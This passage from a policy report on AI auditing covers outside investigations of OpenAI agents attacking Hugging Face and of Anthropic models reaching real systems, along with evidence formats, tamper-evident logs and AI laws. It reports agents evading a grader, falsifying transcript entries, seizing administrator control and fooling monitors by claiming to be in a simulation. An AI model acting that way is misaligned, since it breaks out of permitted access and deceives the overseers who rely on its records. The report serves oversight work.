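The board proved useful for checking whether the transcripts were complete, since complete transcripts should contain the author of every message. The researchers drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could find the author for only three of those 15. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere between about 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and could trace a quarter of them. OpenAI put the true figure at roughly 30% because the search had missed some matches.

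OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but had missed most of the relevant activity. OpenAI's staff may not have known this, since their investigation was still under way. Without the message board, the outsiders could not have measured how much was missing.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the board during the attack. This time, the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. They still lacked parts of many transcripts, so they estimate that they had only a little over 90% of the activity.

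The additional records let the researchers correct some basic misunderstandings. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Until then, they hadn't been certain that each name on the board always belonged to the same agent.

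Under the original plan, the public would presumably have received a report based on about 285 selected transcripts. On 3 August, the researchers had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and having them describe in the report what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would take much longer, but less than two weeks later it supplied most of what they wanted. It deserves credit for changing its mind, though it could have kept to its original decision.

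The researchers also needed a lot of computing power. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Goyal and colleagues treat access, data and computing power as separate resources in an audit, and in this case the auditee, OpenAI, supplied all three.

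OpenAI also supplied the model used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. A human auditor who had taken part in the events would be disqualified. The model produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the researchers sometimes overlooked for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

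### Two accounts of the same attack

The outside investigators reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents apparently expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, so they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI did not run that check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

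This difference affects what a company should fix. If the agents had wanted the answers, storing them more securely might have prevented the attack. If they wanted to deceive the scorer, more secure storage would not have removed the motive, and the company should also worry about its logs.

The logs proved unreliable because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler ones, and their search missed some cases that they discovered by other means. Auditors usually worry that the company being audited has edited the records, but here the system under investigation had edited them, so even a fully cooperative company could have handed over false records without knowing.

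OpenAI, however, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are different from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. The published reports don't settle this. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their inquiry. Even so, without that inquiry, readers would have had no reason to question OpenAI's statement about the logs or its explanation of the motive.

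### Access without anyone responsible for looking

The inquiry's timing fits the claim that audits without guaranteed access lead companies to manage risks reactively. The outsiders arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and selected the first records. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the world knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, so it would probably have discovered the compromise of its own systems anyway, but it might not have told the public.

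But lack of access can't explain why OpenAI itself failed to prevent the attack. It owned the records, and its staff had seen some of the most important signs two weeks in advance. The failure in June was that they let the test continue after detecting the behaviour. Having evidence doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, or that those who read it can persuade the right people to act.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Many of its planned changes concern who must check such signals and who may stop a test. Monitors will read the reasoning of agents that use tools, and staff will receive the most serious alerts at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

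OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, and METR has since reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. An alert on 10 July would have helped only if the staff had reacted differently from their colleagues on 27 June.

An outside evaluator embedded at OpenAI who read the alert in June might have asked why agents with separate tasks were leaving each other messages, and she would have had 14 days to get an answer. If she could report to the board or a regulator, the on-call staff couldn't have closed the matter by themselves. But she might also have agreed with their decision to close it. The alert looks alarming now because everyone knows what followed, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.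 If only one in a hundred came before an attack, stopping the test for every alert would have been needless 99 times out of 100.

The outside inquiry's scope excluded OpenAI's response to the warnings, so the public has only the company's account of why the test continued. That account gives no reasons for the advice of 27 June. This may be the most important gap in the evidence for anyone who wants to prevent another incident.

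Officials have sought records and answers from OpenAI. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked the company to release the logs of the incident and answer questions by 24 August. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected to redactions in its report. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which the company can't simply decline as it could a letter or a request from METR.

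Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. At present, officials who can demand the transcripts may struggle to interpret them, and the specialists who understand them need an invitation to see them.

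This case shows that a company with full access to its own records can fail to act on early signs, and that outsiders can correct a company's account of an incident within a month. But a single case can't show how often companies overlook such signs, or whether an outsider with an access right would have prevented the attack. Cases like this one become public because something went wrong. If a company reads an alert in time and stops the test, outsiders may never hear about it.

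### The transcripts Anthropic had overlooked

Anthropic had also held evidence without reading it. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

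The review had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents, and discovered a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had held this evidence for about seven months and had already searched for this kind of problem, but it found the missing files only while preparing for an outside investigation, before METR had to read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

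Wijk and colleagues could read what OpenAI's agents had written but could not run the main model, and Anthropic's work also suggests what they lost as a result. In July, Anthropic had described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the environment look more real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, based on these experiments, a closer reading of the transcripts and an analysis of the model's activations.

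The experiments are also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's confidence in its monitoring. Anthropic found that one group of its new monitors would have missed what Mythos 5 did because they read its reasoning and accepted its claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks instead of two days, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to an extension. METR had not published its findings by 23 November 2026.

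## Standard evidence formats, reliable records and confidential inspection

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident struggled to get complete transcripts from OpenAI. A standard evidence format could prevent some of this difficulty by specifying in advance which records a company must keep and hand over. Auditors also need to know that nobody has edited the records, and companies need assurance that their secrets won't leak.

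### A record of one decision

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a small test of a company's records. An examiner picks one recent case that an AI system influenced, and the company has to reconstruct it within a set time, such as 72 hours. The reconstruction should show what happened, which system was running, where the key inputs came from, who was responsible for reviewing the case and what changed afterwards.

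Suppose the case is a woman whose application the vendor's hiring model rejected. A minimal file would have six fields.

| Field | Example | Question the auditor can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Build 3.2, cut-off 0.60 | Is the model I am testing the one that rejected her? |
| Input | The application as the model received it | Would the result change if I removed the women's chess club? |
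| Output | Score 0.56, "reject" | How close was she to an interview? |
| Human action | A recruiter confirmed the rejection after nine seconds | Did anyone really review the model's decision? |
| Time | 12 May, 14:03 | Did this happen before or after engineers raised the cut-off? |
| Later changes | Cut-off lowered to 0.50 on 3 June, with the approver's name | Did the vendor notice the problem and respond? |

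The fields are useful only if the company can connect them. The Regulatory Review describes a hypothetical firm whose AI tool gave a safety complaint low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no time-stamped record linking the complaint to the tool's output, any human review and the final decision. The examiner has to rely on inference and the firm's own account. The missing record reveals a weakness that the firm should fix before a second test, but it doesn't prove that the firm did anything wrong.

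An auditor can't tell from one complete file whether the model discriminates. Detecting a moderate bias takes over a thousand applications from each sex, so the auditor needs the same fields for every other applicant.

The model version is probably the hardest field to get right, because a version number can stay the same while the vendor changes the instructions, a safety filter or the documents the model uses. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, configuration and context that produced it. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not define such a link. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version at least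 an arbitrary ID, which would identify it without revealing how it works.

### What investigators can reconstruct

Some evidence disappears unless the company saves it at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the records of an AI system by how quickly they vanish. The values in a processor's memory may not survive a single request. The full text that the model received, including its instructions and any documents it looked up, usually disappears with the request unless it is logged. Stored logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest, but those usually stay with the developer, where the customer who first notices the harm can't get them. A right of access is no help if nobody saved the record, so an evidence format has to specify what to save as well as what to hand over.

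The paper illustrates this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate:

- The model's developer has the weights and training data. It traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence.
- The firm has grey-box access. It matches logs with prompts and documents and shows that a suspicious document can't explain the behaviour by itself. Since it can't inspect the model, it has only medium confidence in its account.
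- The regulator has black-box access. It can show that the assistant misbehaved systematically, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs. The developer has also updated the model since, so the regulator may be testing a different one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their method on real investigations, and they warn that even the developer's techniques are often approximate for large models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators could reconstruct the attack from transcripts without the main model, but they could not test its causes.

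### Describing the tests and the auditors

Audits also produce their own evidence, mostly test results, which are often hard to compare. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on one knowledge test include both 63.7 and 48.8 because different software ran the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that records who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. The format can also store every question and answer.

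More than 200,000 results converted from 31 existing formats had large gaps. With each format weighted equally, an average of 27% of results included the platform that ran the model, and 23% included the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

The common format exposed errors. The researchers reran 14 tests on three models and compared the results with the official ones, answer by answer. In one test, some of the official answers were blank and had scored zero. In another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe. An overall score would have hidden both faults. But the format did not always show why results differed. Contributors may also leave most fields blank, which allows the collection to include older results but lets developers choose what to omit.

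Readers of an audit report also need to know about the auditors. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every report cover who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 1.25 for what the auditors examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and pay. Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources. Three covered selection, pay or conflicts of interest, mostly for the people who provided human comparison scores rather than for the auditors. No report explained what would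 make its findings out of date.

These omissions matter because a clean result after five days with a chat window is much less reassuring than one after ten weeks with internal records. METR's 2026 reviews describe its access and publication terms in some detail, so practice may have improved since then. Official guidance had similar gaps. Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers another reporting template, with a log of each test as it was run and criteria for repeating it.

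The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 applies to the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures organisations use to control their AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, it governs the impartiality of these bodies. It does not address whether their AI tools share weaknesses with the systems they check, or whether someone could have altered the evidence. This certification covers how a company manages its AI, so a buyer shouldn't read it as a finding that a particular model is safe.

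Practitioners largely agree on what a good audit needs. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 of them to rate 43 requirements for robustness audits, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. Their comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. Nobody has tested whether audits that meet these requirements work better.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A company can fill in every field and edit the records afterwards. Hash-chained logs make these edits detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a record, and even a small change to the record gives a different hash. Suppose the hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash + the applicant's score), and three applicants score 91, 56 and 48.

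1. The program calculates a hash for the first entry. There is no previous hash, so the result is 7 × 0 + 91 = 91.
2. It uses each hash to calculate the next. The second is 7 × 91 + 56 = 693, which gives 93. The third is 7 × 93 + 48 = 699, which gives 99.
3. The company sends the latest hash, 99, to someone it doesn't control, such as the auditor.

If the vendor later changes the second score from 56 to 46, the second hash becomes 83 and the third becomes 29. The auditor is holding 99, so she knows that someone has altered the log. She needs her own copy of the hash because otherwise the vendor could edit the score and recalculate the whole chain. An altered log would still match a two-digit hash by chance about once in a hundred tries, but real hashes have so many possible values that finding a match is practically impossible.

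The chain cannot show that an entry was true. If an AI agent falsifies an entry before the program hashes it, as agents might have done with some of OpenAI's transcripts, the chain preserves the falsehood.

It also cannot show that the company logged everything. If the vendor never logs the rejected women, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. An auditor can find such a gap only by comparing the log with a separate count, such as the number of applications the employer received. The investigators at OpenAI similarly used the agents' message board to estimate how many transcripts were missing.

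A log can be accurate but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses with a tool that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. Each hash correctly matched what the tool had read, but for 74 addresses the tool returned exactly the limit, so those hashes may cover only the beginning of the content. The paper therefore argues that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the company left out and why.

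### Grading a check by auditor, system and evidence

The same paper's protocol grades audits on three scales. One is independence, on which the EU's platform auditors fall short of a 3. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Who checks | With what AI system | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting as the auditee | The system's own account |
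| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version, but shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records whose hashes an outsider holds |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component | Records from hardware that proves which program produced them |

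The second scale matters when auditors use AI to read the evidence, as the Hugging Face investigators did with one of OpenAI's own models. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect. If the errors of n AI auditors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. The paper cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand AI auditors would be worth slightly less than two.

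The paper also calculates how often different audits would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed, based on the type of fault each audit handles worst. An outside firm using the auditee's model family would succeed 8.9% of the time, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with an unrelated system and the best evidence would succeed 51.6% of the time. An auditor appointed by a regulator, with an unrelated system but only the provider's logs, would never detect an operator rewriting a log.

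These figures are based on assumptions, not measurements. The assumption that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it catches looks too generous. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported only about 35% of violations, though some had probably missed violations because they skipped the sampling. Replacing 90% with 35% lowers the success rate of an outside firm with an unrelated system and the best evidence from 77.3% to about 30%.

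The overall grade can also mislead, so readers need all three grades. The internal team above has an overall grade of 1, which is below the paper's provisional minimum for high-risk uses. In the paper's model, however, it is more likely to succeed than an audit with a 2 on every scale, which succeeds 45.8% of the time.

### Why both sides want secrecy

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Bucknall and colleagues explain that weights are expensive to produce and that a thief could sell them or use them to cause harm. Details of a model's architecture and training would help competitors, and even output probabilities can reveal something about its design. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects. A description of the safety filters would help people get around them.

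A company may want secrecy for less respectable reasons, such as hiding its training data from copyright holders or selling a different version of a model from the one it shows auditors.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions and procedures confidential. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, and if it knows the procedure, it can prepare for the test. Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, which matched the published procedure, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer could do this more easily, because it normally hosts the model and knows when a test is taking place.

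If auditors keep their methods secret, however, outsiders can't judge their work and the developer can't help improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who thought they could have helped METR's predecessor find more in an early audit if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that auditors could get much of this benefit from deeper access and more information, even if they sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows.

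### Inspection without handing over the model

The simplest solution is on-site review, in which the auditor examines the evidence at the company, so the weights and documents never leave. This works with ordinary technology and lets the auditor follow up unexpected findings. But it takes a lot of staff time on both sides, and the developer can watch which tests the auditor runs. Bucknall and colleagues make the same criticism of the methods Casper and colleagues proposed for giving auditors deep access on the developer's own servers.

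A clean room is a closed computer environment in which the auditor can analyse the evidence but take out only approved results. It suits records about individuals, because the auditor can take out a table of totals without any names. Someone has to check each result, and if the company does this, it can delay or block an awkward one. In one system that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer must approve the auditor's code before it runs, which reveals the auditor's test. A neutral intermediary could run the clean room instead, but both sides would have to trust it, and the developer would have to give up some control.

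Cryptography can let an auditor verify which model made a decision without seeing the model's weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The hiring vendor could first publish a hash of its model's weights, which commits it to that model. The auditor would then send 200 applications, and the vendor would return the decisions with a proof that the committed model made them. This would rule out the substitutions that went unnoticed in the experiment on falsified answers.

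The proof doesn't show that the vendor uses the same model for its customers, unless its decisions for them come with proofs too. It also covers only the question the auditor asked. Bucknall and colleagues review two proposals for such audits. Both protect the developer's secrets but expose the auditor's, because the developer can see the whole audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports that the technology for proving a model's outputs is not yet ready for practical use with frontier models.

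A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, could in principle protect both sides by running the model on the test questions inside the enclave and releasing only the score. But the demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only standard tests and revealed the model's architecture to the auditor. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

These methods weaken the secrecy objection, but a company can still refuse to use any of them. Only on-site review and clean rooms are practical for a broad audit of a frontier company today, and neither hides the auditor's tests from a developer that runs the computers.

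### Evidence from tagged financial reports

Nobody has measured whether standard evidence formats help AI auditors find more problems or lead AI companies to act sooner. The case file, audit cards and grading protocol are supported by argument, surveys and assumed numbers. The closest measurements come from companies' own accounts.

Since 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to file accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard tag to each figure. The tags let a program identify a number as revenue or debt and compare it across thousands of companies. By June 2026, 43 of the 55 types of filing covered by the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026) required some machine-readable data. The report cites studies in which AI language models made fewer errors with structured data than with ordinary web pages. This difference may matter for auditors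 who rely on AI to read records.

*Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (2019) suggests that the format changed companies' behaviour. The study examined discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' accounting choices. Large unexplained accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Companies had to adopt XBRL in three stages, so the researchers could compare those already using it with those still waiting. Discretionary accruals fell after adoption.

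*Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?* (Xu, 2024), a later study, found a clearer effect on the regulator than on the companies. It examined a newer version of the format that made whole reports easier for programs to read. Large companies had to adopt it in June 2019 and smaller ones one or two years later. After the change, the SEC became 52% more likely to send the large companies a letter questioning their reports, relative to the smaller ones. The letters raised more issues and came sooner. The effect was stronger when SEC staff were busier, which suggests the format saved them time.

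Xu found no significant change in the quality of the companies' reporting, at least over the four quarters after adoption. So the format apparently helped the regulator find more to question, but there was no clear evidence that companies had begun to report more carefully.

Company auditors seem to have worked faster too. *The Effect of the SEC's XBRL Mandate on Audit Report Lags* (Eshleman, Amin and Feng, 2017) found that large and mid-sized American companies got their audit reports sooner after adopting XBRL. However, *Reimagining Financial Reporting*, a review of 155 articles, found mixed results overall. Delays and information gaps shrank, but reporting became more complex, costs rose for smaller firms, and the effect on analysts' forecasts varied.

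The direct costs of preparing XBRL files are modest. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2024) cites a survey of 1,032 smaller companies in 2018 that paid a median of $2,500 a year to have others prepare the files. A survey of 139 mostly larger companies found a median cost of $7,500 per quarterly report, or $22,500 a year for the three quarterly reports alone. Costs tend to fall with experience. The report also says tagged data helped the SEC screen thousands of companies for manipulated earnings, which led to charges against six companies in four years.

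A standard format for AI evidence would probably cost more at first than XBRL did, and work less well. Accountants had agreed on the meaning of "revenue" long before there was an XBRL tag for it, but AI developers have no agreed definition of a near miss or an adequate safeguard. Standard tags would help little if each company applied them to different things.

### Box-ticking and new risks

Critics of fixed formats worry that companies will fill in the required fields and neglect everything else. A format can also direct auditors to the risks its designers already knew about. New York's fixed table of impact ratios, for instance, leaves out most of what could go wrong with a hiring tool.

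The XBRL evidence gives some support to strict formats. Companies can create their own tags when no standard tag fits. In the 2019 study, using standard tags was associated with lower discretionary accruals, but using custom tags was not. Custom tags may help companies avoid comparison, although companies with unusual businesses also need them more often. Strict tags don't guarantee accurate data. The trade publication CFO Dive reported limited enforcement of the rules on using tags correctly, though the SEC has since written to some companies about their tagging.

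New risks are harder to capture in a standard format. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a software store as a message board. A form for test scores and confirmed incidents would probably have had no field for this. Raw logs would have included it, but an auditor would have needed the time and curiosity to find it.

A format can allow for this by setting only a minimum. The six fields for each decision would be compulsory, and the auditor could also ask for any related record and describe anything that didn't fit the fields. Batzner and colleagues use a similar design, with typed fields for common information, a free field for the rest, and new versions as new kinds of system appear.

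Random selection also helps prevent box-ticking, as with the 8 controls out of 20 in the earlier example. Under the proposal in The Regulatory Review, the examiner could ask for any recent case, so a company that prepared a few perfect files would soon get caught. But the examiner still needs a complete list of cases to choose from, and the company usually supplies that list.

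## What current laws and government agreements let auditors see

No AI law in the United States or the European Union yet gives private auditors a right to see how a company manages the risks of its frontier models. Illinois will grant one from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would grant a stronger one. Regulators can already demand more access, especially in the EU.

The six sets of rules that matter most include California's SB 53, which covers frontier developers, and SB 1119, a 2026 California bill that covers companion chatbots. They also include the Illinois law SB 315 and the White House accord, under which six companies have made voluntary promises to the US government.

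| | EU AI Act and its code | California SB 53 | California SB 1119 (bill) | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators can get | Documents, data, code, model access | Incident reports, quarterly risk summaries | Audit findings | As SB 53, plus redacted audit reports | Unredacted assessments and the evidence behind them | Nothing specified |
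| What private auditors can get | Data, for certifiers of some high-risk systems; otherwise what the company agrees to | Nothing | Depends on the audit procedures | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Records, staff and systems | What the company agrees to |
| Before harm or after it | Both | Risk summaries before, incident reports mostly after | Before, yearly | Audits before, incident reports mostly after | Before, at least every six months for the largest companies | Before, but with no date for finishing |
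| Maximum cost of refusal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Lawsuits | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The company, or the Commission for its own experts | No auditor required | Probably the operator | The company | The company, but only licensed firms may assess the largest | The company |
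| What becomes public | Some summaries | Safety framework, report on each model | Yearly overview; audit reports stay confidential | Redacted audit report | Redacted audit and assessment reports | Nothing specified |
| Format | Set contents for documents, few rules for logs | None prescribed | Set contents for audit reports | Set contents for audit reports, machine-readable risk summaries | As Illinois, and the regulator may prescribe more | None |

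Most of these formats apply to reports, not to the evidence behind them. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act specifies which logs a developer must keep, so an auditor could have a right to see records that the developer did not keep.

### What EU regulators may demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A high-risk system must automatically record events that could reveal a risk, and its provider must keep these logs for at least six months. The Act in effect requires providers to collect leading indicators, but an auditor who comes once a year could find half of the year's logs gone.

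National regulators can demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

Private certification firms, called notified bodies, have a similar right to the data and, as a last resort, to the trained model and its parameters. However, the Act requires a notified body mainly for some biometric systems. So the hiring vendor from the earlier examples could certify its own model, and no outsider would have to see its data before the model went on sale. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

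The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or with deeper access, including to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

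The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out such an evaluation. Unlike most evaluators of frontier models, these experts would not be chosen by the developer, and the developer could not turn them away. But the right of access would belong to the Commission, which decides when to use it, so the experts couldn't begin an inquiry on their own.

The Act's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to routine outside evaluation. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. After release, they promise some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version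 with the fewest safeguards.

These promises apply before release, which makes it easier to find problems early. However, the developer chooses the evaluators and is the first to judge whether an exception applies.

### Why SB 53 may not have covered the Hugging Face breach

California's *SB 53*, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, relies more on disclosure than inspection. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model. They must also send California's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

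*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, though, so officials may have little to check a company's summary against except its other documents. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the state, and the law forbids retaliation against them. They may be the most likely source of information that a company left out.

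SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Commentators said that this duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them clearly don't fit:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results. The agents copied Hugging Face's code, but nobody was hurt.
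- A catastrophic risk materialises. This requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results. OpenAI's agents were arguably out of control, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

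Whether the fourth kind applies is arguable. It could apply because agents falsified entries in their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small experiments that did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and outsiders found the falsified entries only in mid-August, a month after the attack.

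The FRONTIER Act drops the condition of death or injury from the first and third kinds. Any loss of control would count, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. If staff had recognised the 27 June alert as a loss of control, the report would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in.

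That is the most favourable reading. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI's staff seem to have thought they were dealing with a fault in one program. An official would also have had to read the report and act on it within days. If the bill required reports even when no one was injured, the regulator would receive many more of them, mostly about harmless incidents, and would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

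The EU's code is also broader than SB 53. Signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a model that isn't yet on the market, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Illinois and the other states

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to give auditors of frontier developers a right of access. California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that in most other respects the act closely follows New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, including SB 53's list of critical safety incidents.

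From 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

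The Illinois Act gives auditors a right of access to materials, but it doesn't mention staff or working systems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents may get no further than one with none. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as saying, "These auditors need access to people, primarily." An Illinois auditor could argue that the Act implies a right to interview staff, but a company could resist.

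The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make a large inquiry impossible. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. An auditor who could not copy the files or run software on them would have to read a small sample manually.

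The scope of the audit is also narrow. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include following its own safety framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it perfectly and get a good report.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The state receives the redacted version too. If the developer has removed the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, the Act gives officials no clear right to see it.

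Refusing an auditor's request for records could cost a company little. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the audit requirement covers. The Act penalises failing to have the required audit but doesn't list obstructing an auditor as a separate violation, so a court might have to decide whether an audit without the requested records meets the requirement.

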